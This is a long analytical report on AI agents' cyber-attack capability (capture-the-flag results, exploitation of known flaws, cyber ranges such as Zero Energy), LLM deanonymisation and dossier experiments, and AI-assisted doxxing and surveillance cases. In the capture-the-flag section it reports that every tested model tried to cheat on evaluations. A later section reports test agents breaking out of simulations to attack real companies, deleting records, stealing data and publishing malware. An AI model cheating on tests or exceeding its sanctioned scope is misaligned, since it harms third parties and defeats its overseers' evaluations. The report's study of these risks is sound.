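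This fits Anthropic's finding that few accounts used AI deep inside a network, and Microsoft can see attacks made with any model. But it can miss AI use that leaves no clear trace, so it may undercount such attacks. Microsoft also dates the first autonomous attacks of increasing complexity outside the laboratory to July 2026, four months after Anthropic's sample ended. They include what it calls the first documented automated ransomware extortion. The ARTEX attack framework appeared at about the same time. The share of attackers who use agents inside networks may therefore already be well above 6.5%.

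## Tests of how well agents can attack computer systems

Test results include an agent's failures as well as its successes, unlike most records of real misuse. The tests range from puzzles on one practice machine to attacks on a working network with its owner's permission. Testers usually switch off the safeguards that would make a model refuse, to find the limit of its ability, so a member of the public using the released version would often be able to do much less with it.

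### Capture-the-flag puzzles

In a capture-the-flag puzzle, the agent has to break into a small practice system and retrieve a hidden string of text, the "flag". Scoring is easy because the agent either retrieves the flag or does not.

The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) tests models on 95 narrow tasks in four tiers of difficulty, covering skills such as attacking websites and working out what a program does without its source code. On the expert tasks, the average pass rate was 71.4% for OpenAI's GPT-5.5, 68.6% for Claude Mythos Preview, 52.4% for GPT-5.4 and 48.6% for Claude Opus 4.7, according to Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation*. Computing's *Claude Mythos Preview shows “unprecedented” attack capability, warns AI Safety Institute* gives 73% for Mythos Preview, so a gap of two or three points between models probably means little.

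Passing a test shows that the model can apply a particular skill to a target that someone else has chosen and confirmed is solvable. Real attackers have no such guarantee, and much of their work is deciding where to look.

Capturing the flag doesn't always prove that an agent has the skill being tested, either. The Decoder's *Every frontier AI model tested by Britain's safety institute tried to cheat* reports that AISI checked five models from OpenAI and Anthropic for cheating, and that all five tried to get around the rules, using shortcuts, workarounds or explicitly prohibited actions. A shortcut can be a sign of ability, since a criminal could also use an easier way in. But it makes a score on a cryptography puzzle, for example, a poor measure of how well the model does cryptography.

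Some of these puzzles have also become too easy to show how much the strongest models have improved. Irregular, a company that tests the security risks of AI models, gave GPT-6 Astra and its predecessor GPT-5.6 Sol sets of short challenges sorted by skill. Its *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* reports that Astra scored 100% in both network attack and finding and exploiting flaws, against 94% and 85% for Sol. Scores for evasion, the skill of avoiding detection, hardly changed, with 52% for Astra and 51% for Sol.

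### Reproducing known vulnerabilities

A more realistic test uses flaws from real software. In *LLM Agents can Autonomously Exploit One-day Vulnerabilities*, Fang, Bindu and colleagues (2024) collected 15 flaws that were already public but that some users might not have patched. Their GPT-4 agent exploited 13 of them (87%) when given each flaw's description from CVE, the public catalogue of software vulnerabilities, but only one (7%) without the description. GPT-3.5, the open-source models they tested and two open-source security scanners exploited none.

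The result drew a lot of attention, but the sample was small. With 13 of 15 flaws exploited, the true success rate for similar flaws could plausibly be anywhere from about 60% to 98%. Chris Rohlf, a security researcher, raised a more serious objection. Working exploits for many of these flaws were already online and the agent could search the web, so it may have found and adapted one. This would also help explain why it did so badly without the description, which told it what to search for.

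An attacker doesn't care who wrote the exploit. A vulnerability's description is available to anyone once the vendor publishes a patch, and that was the starting point for the exploit_agent system that Google found in 2026. The 87% figure is more relevant to that kind of attack, and the 7% figure is more relevant to the discovery of zero-days.

Models have since become far better at finding flaws. Anthropic tests this with a benchmark of 1,829 published vulnerabilities. Pogorelec (2026) reports in *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* that Claude Mythos 5.2 rediscovered 89.6% of these vulnerabilities and that Claude Opus 5.5, with its safeguards disabled, rediscovered 81.3%. These results are not directly comparable with the series that Fang and colleagues began, because finding a flaw is a different task from exploiting it.

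A model tested on published flaws may have read about them in training. OpenAI's figures for GPT-6 Astra suggest that this matters. noze's *GPT-6 Astra* lists a score of 100% on ExploitBench, a test of writing exploits, but 39% on a version dated June to August 2026. If the newer version uses flaws published in those months, as the date suggests, Astra can have seen little or nothing about them before the test. The newer flaws may also just be harder, but 39% is probably the better guide to what Astra can do with unfamiliar flaws.

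Bugs that nobody has published avoid this problem, because a model can't have memorized them. Mozilla, which makes the Firefox browser, spent 2026 searching its code with successive Claude models. Brian Grinstead, an engineer at Mozilla, said in a remark quoted by Pogorelec that each round had left fewer and subtler bugs to find. Even so, Mythos 5.2 roughly doubled the discovery figures of Mythos 5.1. Mozilla works closely with Anthropic, so this evidence comes from a partner, and many bugs never lead to a usable exploit.

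Passing this kind of test shows that an agent can exploit a flaw in real software when it is given a target. The agent doesn't have to find a victim running the vulnerable version, and the test ends where an intruder would start exploring the network.

### Cyber ranges

A cyber range tests whether an agent can join the stages of an attack. In the ranges AISI uses, an agent gets a goal, such as finding a protected piece of data, and works towards it alone over many steps.

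AISI's cyber range The Last Ones simulates a 32-step attack on a small, weakly defended company network, from reconnaissance to full control. In April 2026, Mythos Preview became the first model to complete it. Computing reports that the model completed the attack in 3 of 10 attempts and averaged 22 steps. In May, AISI reported that a newer version of Mythos Preview had also solved Cooling Tower, a simulated industrial control system on which every earlier model had failed.

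| Range | Model | Attempts solved |
|---|---|---|
| The Last Ones | Mythos Preview, April version | 3 of 10 |
| The Last Ones | GPT-5.5 | 2 of 10, later 3 of 10 |
| The Last Ones | Mythos Preview, newer version | 6 of 10 |
| Cooling Tower | Mythos Preview, newer version | 3 of 10 |
| Zero Energy | GPT-5.6 Sol | None |
| Zero Energy | GPT-6 Astra | 11 of 11 completed |
| Zero Energy | GPT-6.2 Astra | 12 of 12 |

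With only ten attempts, the rise from 3 to 6 could easily be luck, although solving Cooling Tower makes a real improvement more likely.

Some people doubted that Mythos Preview was as exceptional as Anthropic had suggested. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) reports their argument that GPT-5.5 performed about as well on a range of cyber benchmarks. AISI's results partly support this. But the argument concerns Anthropic's lead over OpenAI, and it is hardly more reassuring for two companies to have such a model than for one.

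### How small failures add up over a long attack

Long attacks are hard for an agent because one unrepaired failure can end them. If an attack has *n* steps, the agent succeeds at each with probability *p*, and any failure is final, then its chance of completing the attack is *p*ⁿ. Under these assumptions, an agent that succeeds at 95% of steps has about a 19% chance of completing a 32-step attack.

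The same formula shows why agents' success rate on a range can rise suddenly. To complete 32 steps in 3 of 10 attempts, an agent needs a success rate of about 96.3% per step. To complete them in 6 of 10, it needs about 98.4%, so a gain of about two percentage points per step doubles the number of completed attacks.

Retries change the result far more. If an agent can try a step twice and the tries are independent, it fails the step only when both tries fail. The table gives the chance of completing all 32 steps.

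| Success rate per try | One try per step | Two tries | Three tries |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 3% | 72% | 97% |
| 95% | 19% | 92% | 99.6% |
| 99% | 72% | 99.7% | Over 99.9% |

An agent with a 90% success rate at each step will almost certainly fail at a long attack, but will probably succeed if it can retry each step once. This is one reason the loop matters so much, because an agent that reads an error message and tries something else is retrying the step. It may also be why AISI found that Mythos Preview did better with more computing power, which allows more attempts.

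In practice, retries help less than the table suggests because the attempts are not independent. A model that lacks the necessary idea on one attempt will probably lack it on the next. This effect can be large, as in OpenAI's figures for SRE-Bench, a test of working out how programs function without their source code. According to noze, GPT-5.6 Sol solved 55.9% of the tasks on the first attempt and 68.7% within four, whereas four independent attempts would have solved about 96%. GPT-6 Astra went from 88% to 99.2%, so there were few tasks it still failed after four attempts.

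Some failures also prevent an agent from trying again. Too many wrong passwords will lock an account, and a clumsy exploit may crash the target machine.

If defenders are monitoring the system, the risk of detection also compounds with each try. Suppose the agent with a 90% success rate and two tries per step faces a 2% risk on each try that defenders will notice and remove it. Its chance of completing the attack falls from 72% to 36%, or to 12% if the risk is 5%. These rates are invented, and a real intruder who loses one foothold may have another, but they show why a range without defenders can greatly overstate an agent's chances against an organisation that has them.

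### Zero Energy

AISI's newest results come from a harder range called Zero Energy, which it built in consultation with the British NCSC. Designers normally plant a route through a range so that a solution exists, but AISI planted none in Zero Energy. It set up a company network with stronger security controls, considered how attackers might approach it and had the design reviewed for security, then tested whether models could find a way through.

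According to AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026), published on 1 December, both Astra models solved the Zero Energy range in every completed run, while GPT-5.6 Sol never solved it. GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 runs. GPT-6 Astra succeeded in 11, and an unrelated infrastructure fault stopped its twelfth, as EconoTimes' *OpenAI’s GPT-6.2 Astra Completes All 12 Tests* (2026) explains.

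Twelve successes in 12 attempts are compatible with a true success rate as low as about 78% on this range, but the difference from Sol's results is too large to be due to chance. Sol scored 94% in Irregular's short network attack exercises but failed every attempt on Zero Energy. This is consistent with small chances of failure at each step compounding over a long attack, though the range may also require skills that the short exercises don't test.

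Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) reports that the quickest run took 5 hours 18 minutes and used an estimated $50 of computing. Slower runs may have cost more, but even at several times that price, an attacker could afford many failed attempts.

Thesis9 also cautions that no security team was watching the network and that an error in the setup gave the model a head start. The lack of a security team seems more important, because the Astra models had to get past security controls but not past people who might investigate an alert and cut them off. Irregular's evasion score of 52% leaves it quite uncertain how GPT-6 Astra would have done against such people. The head start mainly weakens the result as evidence about the early part of an attack.

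Repeated break-ins to a single network are also weak evidence of how a model would do against others. Many real networks have no security staff on duty at night and contain forgotten old machines, so they may be easier to attack than Zero Energy. A bank with a good security team is probably harder. The attacker in Unit 42's case had a far lower success rate, but used a weaker model, and many of the targets may not have had the flaws it was looking for.

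*GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the NCSC responded by saying organisations must reassess their resilience now. That seems sensible even with these reservations, given that no model had completed the much easier Last Ones before April. AISI has so far published Zero Energy results only for OpenAI's models and expects to test other companies' models later, so the lack of results for Claude and Gemini is no sign that they would fail.

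OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) describes GPT-6 Astra as the company's first model to reach the "Critical" level of cyber capability. OpenAI uses this term to mean that the model, with the right tools and access, can find unknown flaws in many well-protected systems and develop ways to exploit them without a person guiding each step. OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) includes evaluations of the newer model against the same threshold.

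Irregular agreed that attackers could do meaningful damage to real systems with GPT-6 Astra, but found that the model could not successfully attack fully hardened targets. The two assessments may conflict, depending on how much "well-protected" differs from "fully hardened", which is unclear from the wording. Most organisations are well short of fully hardened, so the limit Irregular found protects few of them.

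### Authorised tests on live networks

Only a real network has real users, clutter and staff, but few studies test agents on one because doing so requires the owner's permission and a good deal of care. In the best known, Stanford University's *Comparing AI Agents to Cybersecurity Professionals in Real-World Penetration Testing* (2025), ten professional penetration testers and several agents looked for weaknesses in a university network of about 8,000 machines. One of the agents was ARTEMIS, an attack framework built by the researchers, in which a main agent assigns work to subagents and a separate component checks their findings.

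ARTEMIS came second, ahead of nine of the ten professionals. Nine of the eleven vulnerabilities it reported were valid (82%). The other agents, including one that ran in OpenAI's Codex, did worse than most of the professionals, so the framework mattered as well as the model.

The agents produced more false positives than the professionals and had trouble with programs that need a mouse and a screen, but they searched systematically and could follow up several leads at once. Some versions of ARTEMIS cost $18 an hour, compared with $60 for a professional tester. A company would also have to pay someone to sort out the false positives. An attacker has less need for this, since trying to exploit a weakness usually shows whether it is real.

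The researchers acknowledge three limits to the study. Participants had up to ten hours of active work, while most penetration tests last one or two weeks, and a person who used the extra time well might have overtaken the agent. The university's IT staff knew about the test and approved suspicious actions they would otherwise have blocked, so the ranking does not measure who would have avoided detection. With ten people, the difference between second place and fourth could also be chance. The result is good evidence that an agent could do a competent tester's work on a real network in late 2025, but its exact rank is much less certain.

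AISI later did a similar test on its own research platform. Over two weeks, its engineering and security teams used several frontier models to look for faulty settings in a staging copy of the platform, and they found and fixed several real problems. This shows that the models are useful to defenders on a system that wasn't designed as a test, but it doesn't measure autonomy because staff worked with the models.

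### Test agents that entered real companies' systems

In the summer of 2026, several AI companies disclosed that agents had attacked real organisations during tests that were meant to stay inside a simulation. McKerchar's *When AI doesn't know the target is real* describes how an OpenAI agent reached the production systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. CNN reported in August that a Meta model had hacked another company during testing, and The Indian Express reported in September that Google's Gemini had hacked three. These unplanned attacks are evidence of what agents can do to organisations that do not know a test is under way.

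The fullest account is *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents*, which Anthropic published in September 2026. It covers four incidents involving four Claude models and seven runs. In each run, one agent worked alone for about 10 to 34 hours, without the safeguards of the released models.

Claude Opus 4.7 attacked a real company in four runs because it shared a name with the exercise's fictional target. The model downloaded user data in bulk and deleted records. Claude Mythos 5 published malicious software that 15 outside systems installed, then used login details from one of them to enter a security company's database. An unreleased research model broke into other organisations' accounts and stopped when it identified them as real. An early version of Claude Opus 4.6 also broke into third parties' systems.

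That last incident dates from January 2026, three months before any model completed The Last Ones, so an agent could get into at least some real systems before one could take over AISI's weakly defended network. Entering one system takes fewer steps than taking over a whole network, and an agent that can reach the entire internet may come across a very weak target.

The incidents don't show how often agents' attacks succeed. Anthropic found three of the four by searching about 141,000 transcripts in which it thought Claude might have had internet access, and the fourth in a separate set that this search had missed. In most of those runs, the agent had no reason to attack an outsider, so dividing incidents by transcripts would not measure how well outsiders were defended. It is also not known how many real systems the agents tried and failed to enter. McKerchar, who works for the security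 company Sophos, argued that the basic security measures of the past three decades still decided the outcome in such cases. The victims' weaknesses may well have been ordinary, although one of the victims was in the security business.

The incidents give a hint about detection, which most of the planned tests leave out. Anthropic learned of the January break-in only in August, when it reviewed its own records. The affected organisations may have noticed an intruder without connecting it to Claude, but apparently none of them had traced the attack to its source in those seven months.

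## Experiments in identifying and profiling people from public data

An agent gets no error message when it links an account to the wrong person, so researchers who test this must know the right answers in advance or ask the people concerned. *Large-scale online deanonymization with LLMs* (Lermen, Paleka and colleagues, February 2026) reports the most detailed tests of this kind. The researchers used LLMs to link many pseudonymous accounts to real names or to other accounts, and concluded that "practical obscurity" no longer protects people who write under a pseudonym.

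### Practical obscurity

Most people leave personal details on many websites. Each detail may be public, but someone has to find them all and work out that they belong to the same person. The privacy that results from this effort is called practical obscurity. *AI Agents Enable Mass Profiling* (Paleka, Lermen and colleagues, 2026) traces the idea through American and European law. In 2014, for example, the EU's highest court told Google to stop listing a 1998 newspaper notice about one man's debt. Although the notice was public, a search engine can still interfere with a person's privacy by gathering such items under their name.

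Even without LLMs, data brokers compile consumer profiles, and a skilled investigator can identify someone from scattered clues. Latanya Sweeney's work showed that zip code, date of birth and gender were enough to single out 87% of Americans. In 2008 Arvind Narayanan and Vitaly Shmatikov linked anonymous Netflix film ratings to public reviews on IMDb. But their method needed data in tables, and a person had to read ordinary posts, which was too expensive to do for everyone.

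### Experiments before 2026

In *Beyond Memorization* (2023), Robin Staab and colleagues had LLMs infer attributes such as location, income and sex from the posts of real Reddit users. The models' first guess was correct up to 85% of the time, and their top three guesses included the correct answer up to 95% of the time. People doing the same work cost about 100 times as much and took 240 times as long.

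But inferring attributes does not by itself identify a writer, since knowing that she is a woman in Leeds still leaves hundreds of thousands of candidates. In *Automated Profile Inference with Language Model Agents*, Du, Li and colleagues later divided the extraction of attributes among several agents. Lermen and colleagues report that this system was 85 to 92% accurate, but note that its developers still searched by hand for the people behind the profiles.

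Other researchers gave the models access to the web. In 2024 Kim and colleagues studied agents that used this access to collect personal data themselves. Fred Heiding and colleagues had agents build profiles of named people from public information and then write phishing emails tailored to them. Lermen and colleagues report that the profiles were comprehensive for 88% of the targets, and that people clicked on the links in these emails about as often as on those in emails written by human experts. Lermen also worked on that experiment, so this account is not independent. The agents started with a person's name, which usually makes the task easier than deanonymisation, where the name has to be worked out from facts about the person.

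### Datasets with known answers

Nobody can check a guess about who owns a truly anonymous account without exposing that person. Lermen and colleagues mostly avoided this problem by using accounts with known owners and hiding the owners' identities from the model.

- Hacker News is a discussion site popular with programmers. Some users link to their page on LinkedIn, the professional networking site. The researchers removed names, links and other direct identifiers from these accounts, then tested whether an LLM could restore the connection.
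- For Reddit's film communities, they treated one person's posts in the largest community and the same person's posts in smaller ones as two separate accounts.
- They also split individual Reddit histories in time, leaving a gap of one year between the halves so that both would not discuss the same events.
- The Anthropic Interviewer dataset contains partly redacted transcripts in which an AI interviewed 125 scientists about their work. Here there was no answer key, and the researchers had to judge the matches themselves.

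For the large tests, the researchers used a system with three main stages. It extracts features that may reveal identity, searches for candidates with similar features, and checks the best candidates to reject false matches. The system is a workflow rather than an agent because the researchers fixed the order of the steps. They tested agents separately, on smaller samples, and let them search the whole internet.

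### What the agents and the workflow achieved

Recall is the share of true matches that the system finds, and precision is the share of its claimed matches that are correct. A system can raise its precision by answering only when its confidence is high, but then it finds fewer people.

The agents' results were as follows:

| Sample | People | Correctly identified | Wrongly identified | Precision |
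|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hacker News users | 338 | 226 (67%) | 25 | 90% |
| Academics on Reddit | 25 | 13 (52%) | 5 | 72% |
| Reddit users discussing careers | 36 | 9 (25%) | 1 | 90% |
| Anthropic Interviewer scientists | 33 | 9 (27%) | 2 | 82% |

Each profile cost $1 to $4, or roughly $1.50 to $6 per correct identification on Hacker News. Lermen and colleagues estimate that a dedicated investigator would need hours to do what the agent did in minutes, but they did not have people attempt the same cases.

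The interview result is the closest to a real attack, because the participants had not chosen to reveal who they were, but it is also the least certain. The 33 were scientists who had discussed their past research, which gave the agent more clues than it would have had for the others. Tianshi Li had earlier identified 6 of 24 scientists from the same dataset, a similar rate.

The workflow produced the larger numbers. The comparison method in the last column is an adaptation of Narayanan and Shmatikov's.

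| Task | Candidates | LLM recall at 90% precision | LLM recall at 99% precision | Non-LLM recall at 99% precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LinkedIn to Hacker News | About 89,000 | 54.2% | 45.1% | 0.1% |
| Reddit film communities | 9,781 | 8.5% | 2.8% | 0% |
| Split Reddit histories | 10,000 | 67.3% | 38.4% | 0.2% |

The abstract reports up to 68% recall at 90% precision, compared with near 0% for the best non-LLM method. The 68% is the highest result, from matching LinkedIn profiles to Hacker News accounts with only 1,000 candidates. With 89,000 candidates, recall fell to about 55%. The 45.1% in the table is also uncertain, because another analysis in the same paper gives 33% for that task at 99% precision.

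The older method scored near 0% even though it ranked the right account first for 5.1% of people on the Hacker News task, because it couldn't tell those correct matches from its many errors. Much of the LLMs' advantage came from recognising bad matches. Without the checking stage, the new system's recall at 99% precision on that task was 4.4%.

### What 90% precision means for the people named

Suppose someone uses a system with 68% recall and 90% precision to search for 1,000 people, all of whom are in the data. The system proposes a match for about 756 of them, of which 680 (90%) are correct and about 76 are wrong. It gives no answer for the other 244.

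The searcher doesn't know which 76 are wrong. A fraudster may not care, because emailing the wrong person costs almost nothing. An employer looking for the author of an anonymous complaint might dismiss the wrong person, and a stalker might go to a stranger's home. That stranger may never have used the site and has no way of knowing that a program has connected them to it.

The example also assumes that everyone searched for is in the data. In practice many won't be, and each of them is a chance to accuse somebody falsely. Lermen and colleagues express this as

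Precision = *πR* / (*πR* + *πW* + (1 − *π*)*F*)

where *π* is the share of people searched for who have a match in the data, *R* is recall, *W* is the rate of wrong matches among people who have a match, and *F* is the rate at which the system names anybody at all for people who have none. In the example *R* is 0.68 and *W* is 0.076. If *F* is also 0.076, an invented figure, then 1,000 searches give these results:

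| Share of people who are in the data | Correct matches | Wrong matches | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 680 | 76 | 90% |
| 50% | 340 | 76 | 82% |
| 10% | 68 | 76 | 47% |
| 1% | 7 | 76 | 8% |

The system performs equally well in every row, but in the 10% row it is already wrong more often than right. A searcher who remembers only the advertised 90% will trust it far too much.

A searcher can demand more confidence before accepting a match. Lermen and colleagues calculated that their workflow could still find about 9% of matchable people at 90% precision when only one person in 10,000 had a match. Reaching that precision would require almost no false matches among people without a true match, and they tested only 5,000 such people. Even with no errors in that test, the true error rate could be up to about 0.06%, which would mean as many as 67 wrong names for each right one when matches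 are that rare. The researchers warn that the estimate varies a lot in this range and call the conclusion a conjecture.

### Whether practical obscurity has gone

The samples make identification easier for the LLMs. Someone who links their Hacker News account to LinkedIn probably wasn't trying to hide, and will have mentioned employers and projects that a cautious person would leave out. Lermen and colleagues acknowledge that these edited profiles are much easier to identify than most pseudonymous accounts. The people whose Reddit histories were split had each written at least 200 comments over three years or more, and two halves of one account resemble each other more than a main account resembles one its owner deliberately keeps separate.

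Lermen and colleagues expect lower recall on ordinary accounts but see no reason for wrong guesses to become more common. Even if they are right, having fewer correct matches would lower precision. For example, if correct matches fell from 680 to 200 and wrong matches stayed at 76, precision would drop to about 72%.

People who write more are much easier to identify. Among the film fans, the workflow identified 3.1% of those who had mentioned only one film in both sets of posts and 48.1% of those who had mentioned ten or more, at the same 90% precision. Nearly half the sample was in the one-film group.

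The conclusion that practical obscurity "no longer holds" is therefore too broad for this evidence. It fits people who have written a lot under one name, particularly about their work. The same experiments suggest that obscurity still gave considerable protection to people who posted occasionally about films. However, the experiments used models from late 2025, and pseudonymous posts stay online while models improve, so people who rely on a pseudonym for their safety would be unwise to count on the lower figures.

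### Ethical precautions

ETH Zurich's ethics board approved the February study. The researchers didn't try to identify any truly pseudonymous Hacker News or Reddit users, named nobody in the paper, and withheld their code, processed data and details of the agent.

The interview transcripts were the exception, because they came from real scientists whose privacy the redactions were supposed to protect. Lermen and colleagues justified the test partly by pointing out that Li had already carried out a similar attack. That limits the additional harm, but it doesn't amount to the participants' consent. A study at Northeastern University used 822 simulated interviews instead, according to Libnanews' *IA et anonymat* (2026). This exposes nobody, but it is unclear how closely the simulated interviewees resemble real ones.

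The researchers published their results because they thought any moderately capable attacker could already do the same with ordinary models. Withholding the code mainly stops people who could not have built such a system themselves. It also makes the results harder for other researchers to check, but this seems reasonable when the dataset consists of real people's accounts.

### Dossiers on volunteers

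*AI Agents Enable Mass Profiling*, published in December 2026 by several of the same researchers, addressed two gaps in the earlier work. The people profiled had consented and could mark the results, and professional investigators attempted the same task. The agent started with a name and a few details to rule out namesakes, so the task was profiling rather than deanonymisation.

An LLM agent wrote dossiers on about 140 volunteers, 89 of whom read theirs in full and completed a questionnaire. The average dossier had 12,800 words and 12 photographs and cost about $100, according to *Интернет помнит всё, а ИИ знает, где искать. Эпоха цифровой анонимности заканчивается* (Antipov, 2026). The volunteers rated the dossiers' accuracy at 8.2 out of 10 on average. About 80% found at least one fact that they had thought extremely hard to find. The agent had uncovered home addresses, hidden relatives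 and, in one case, an affair.

Paleka and colleagues describe the sources as ones that anyone can query online, which includes more than public web pages. Antipov writes that the sources included commercial databases and services that search leaked data.

For the comparison, three investigators answered 88 questions about seven of the volunteers. They could use their usual paid databases and AI tools.

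| | Questions answered correctly | Average cost |
|---|---|---|
| Investigators, about four hours | 55% | $284 |
| Agent, small budget | 55% | $16 |
| Agent, larger budget | 78% | $70 |

The agent matched the investigators at about an eighteenth of the cost. Seven people are too few to establish the exact cost ratio, and the investigators couldn't interview witnesses or visit places as they normally would. But even if the agent were only five times cheaper, searches that nobody would now pay to run on an ordinary person could become affordable. The experiment supports the claim about practical obscurity better than the February study does, because it directly compares the cost of using people and agents.

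Nearly all the volunteers (97%) found at least one error. The researchers examined 20 dossiers in detail and found that about 3% of the statements were false. They could not determine whether another 2% were true. The agent mistook a Facebook page for a family's cat for a volunteer's sister. It also wrongly accused another volunteer of exaggerating their achievements, which the volunteer said could end a career. Participants judged that 13% of the false statements they assessed could cause serious harm, according to 爱范儿's *AI 已经能开盒所有人* (2026).

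If both rates hold generally, about one statement in 250 is a seriously harmful falsehood. A dossier of 12,800 words may well contain several hundred statements, so it could include one or more of these falsehoods. The volunteers could spot the errors because they knew their own lives, but nothing in the mostly accurate dossier would show a stranger which parts were false.

*Profiling for Pennies* (2026) describes a smaller experiment with a similar purpose, conducted on 30 consenting researchers. They were chosen from the first authors at a computer science conference because they have unusually detailed public records, so the experiment tests the worst case. Among the models tested, Doubao 1.5 Pro refused 70% of the requests and DeepSeek V3 refused none.

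### Naming an author from one text

For each person, the dossier agent did work that would take a human hours. *Frontier models need only one text to unmask its human or AI author* (Iyyer, 2026) tested a much simpler approach. It gave models a single text and asked who wrote it, with no web access and no list of candidates.

The main test in *审稿人匿名的时代结束了！Claude一句话就能找出谁是谁* (一水, 2026) used about 15,000 anonymous reviews written by 3,342 people for ICML 2020, a machine learning conference. The reviews had never been public, so the models could not have seen them in training. One of the researchers had helped to run the conference's programme and so had access to the reviewers' names. Claude Fable 5.2 named the right reviewer for 55% of the texts, compared with 48.8% for Claude Opus 5.5, 22.3% for GPT-6.1 Sol and 5.4% for DeepSeek V4.1 Flash. On Reddit, Fable 5.2 identified the username behind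 69% of comments by users with more than 500 posts in the past year.

Reviewers at such a conference publish papers, and a review's subject already narrows the candidates to a few specialists. Iyyer found that accuracy depended on how much of an author's writing a model had seen in training. The results are therefore alarming for academics, journalists and prolific commenters, but are little evidence of the risk to people who have hardly published anything. A Reddit username also doesn't by itself reveal a person's real name, though it leads to everything else they have posted under it.

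Iyyer's finding also bears on the February study. Lermen and colleagues suspected that Hacker News and Reddit posts were in most models' training data, but argued that memory alone could not explain their results, because the models did better when they reasoned for longer. Memory and reasoning can both contribute, and an attacker benefits either way. But if the results depended largely on familiarity with the posts, they will apply less well to people whose writing the models have never seen.

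### Locating photographs

A photograph can reveal where someone lives or spends time even when the caption doesn't. Jay, Nguyen and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating Precise Geolocation Inference Capabilities of Vision Language Models*, tested models on single Google Street View images from around the world. Many of the models had a median error of less than 300 kilometres. This is impressive for a random stretch of road but too imprecise to find someone's house, since a circle with that radius is larger than the United Kingdom.

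*Assessing the Geolocation Capabilities, Limitations and Societal Risks of Generative Vision-Language Models* (Grainge, Waheed and colleagues, 2025) compared how well 25 models could work out where images were taken, using four sets of images. The models did poorly on generic street views but reached 61% accuracy on pictures like those on social media. Part of the difference may be because holiday pictures tend to show recognisable places.

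*AI Knows Where You Are* (Wang, Shao and Kim, 2025) tested models on Korean street scenes and found that revealing captions substantially improved their accuracy in locating the pictures. The type of input mattered more than the size or design of the model. The models also tended to guess major cities, which may give people in smaller places a little protection and lead to false matches for people in large ones.

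*Evaluation of Geolocation Capabilities of Multimodal Large Language Models* (2025), a review of this research, describes a test in which OpenAI's o3 located privacy-sensitive images far more accurately than non-experts did. All these models are now more than a year old. Most of the tests also used only a picture, whereas an agent compiling a file on someone can check a guessed location against that person's posts, job and friends.

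### Defences

There is more evidence on text anonymisation than on any other defence, and most of it is discouraging. Staab and colleagues found in 2023 that it did not effectively stop models from inferring personal attributes. The February study in effect tested it again, because an LLM had removed names, links and handles from the Hacker News accounts before the agent identified 67% of their owners. The edited text still included employers, places and interests, so the result shows that deleting direct identifiers is weak protection, not that every form of anonymisation is.

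More thorough editing can keep people anonymous. Lermen and colleagues cite a study of court decisions in which even the best LLMs did poorly at identifying people in anonymised legal documents, although they did well on Wikipedia text. They also cite later work by Staab and colleagues in which LLMs anonymised text while keeping it useful. But while a court can remove a party's employer and home town from a judgment without losing the legal point, someone asking strangers for advice about a job often has to mention the job.

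Posting less probably makes a person harder to identify, since film fans who shared one title were identified less often than those who shared ten. But that comparison was between different people, and no one has measured how much deleting old posts protects an individual. Deleting posts also doesn't remove copies of them or anything that friends and relatives upload.

Planting false information looks less promising as a defence. Paleka and colleagues planted harmless decoys about one volunteer, including an invented girlfriend and a changed home town. The agent noted in its dossier that the person seemed to be practising mild deliberate obfuscation, 爱范儿 reports, and the invented girlfriend only made it use about 5% more of its budget. One volunteer is very little evidence, but decoys could easily backfire if they suggest that the person has something to hide.

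Lermen and colleagues propose that platforms limit the rate of access to users' posts, detect automated copying, and restrict bulk exports, but they did not test these measures. The measures should hinder the large-scale workflow most, because it needs thousands of profiles to search through. They would be less effective against an agent that looks up one person through an ordinary search engine, and would have no effect on a model that recognises an author's writing from its training.

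Model providers could also refuse to help. Among the volunteers with dossiers, 42% thought AI assistants should usually refuse to profile people, and 14% thought they should usually agree. Lermen and colleagues are pessimistic about enforcing refusals for deanonymisation, because each step of their workflow looks like harmless summarising, searching or ranking. In the interview test, some of the agents' requests were refused, but the researchers counted these together with cases in which the agent had no answer, so their figures don't show how much protection the refusals gave.

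## Doxxing, stalking and surveillance cases

The clearest public case of doxxing with LLM agents is that of GTG-50029, the hacktivist who used stolen API keys to attack European political parties. This French speaker worked alone in the spring of 2026 and also used Claude against media organisations, think tanks and companies that supply their software. Anthropic tracked 42 targets and found that the hacktivist had broken into at least 14.

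### A political movement searchable by name

The hacktivist took an estimated 12 to 26 gigabytes of databases, including student applications, some from minors, and records of party members and donors. They also took a mailbox of 15,000 messages. A platform for managing political campaigns lost about 140,000 records, some showing people's political opinions.

The hacktivist then built a search service that combined this material with data from older leaks. It held tens of millions of rows, including national health identifiers and information from breaches of the justice system. Anyone who could reach the service could look up people affiliated with the targeted movement by name.

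Much of the harm comes from combining the records. A stolen membership list reveals someone's politics and an old leak may reveal their phone number, but a harasser would previously have had to find and match the two. The service did this for every user. A search by name can also turn up someone with the same name who has nothing to do with the movement. Anthropic doesn't say how many people used the service or whether anyone was harmed through it, so the number of exposed records is the only public measure of the damage.

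Claude's main contribution to the doxxing itself was software. Anthropic stresses that one person created the entire platform, and calls it one of the clearest cases of AI-assisted programming in a mass attack on privacy. But searchable collections of leaked data existed before LLM agents, and Anthropic does not estimate how long the programming would have taken without one. One of the suspected ShinyHunters affiliates, also a French speaker, ran a similar collection alongside the shop for stolen payment cards. A finished search service doesn't need Claude to run, so cutting off the hacktivist's access to Claude could not take it offline.

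### Surveillance by states and their suppliers

Anthropic also disrupted a series of surveillance operations between January and July 2026. The table shows how five of them divided the work.

| Operation | What Claude did | What other tools or people did | Refusals Anthropic mentions |
|---|---|---|---|
| S2T's profiling platform (GTG-54009) | Helped build the platform, sorted posts, wrote briefings and posts for invented people | Supplied the posts | None |
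| Uyghurs in Syria (GTG-14010) | Turned messages into profiles, wrote and translated recruitment messages | Copied the messages in bulk from chat groups | Covert interrogation, large-scale creation of fake personas |
| Religious leaders in Asia (GTG-14020) | Translated, summarised and wrote dossiers | Supplied templates and the political line | None |
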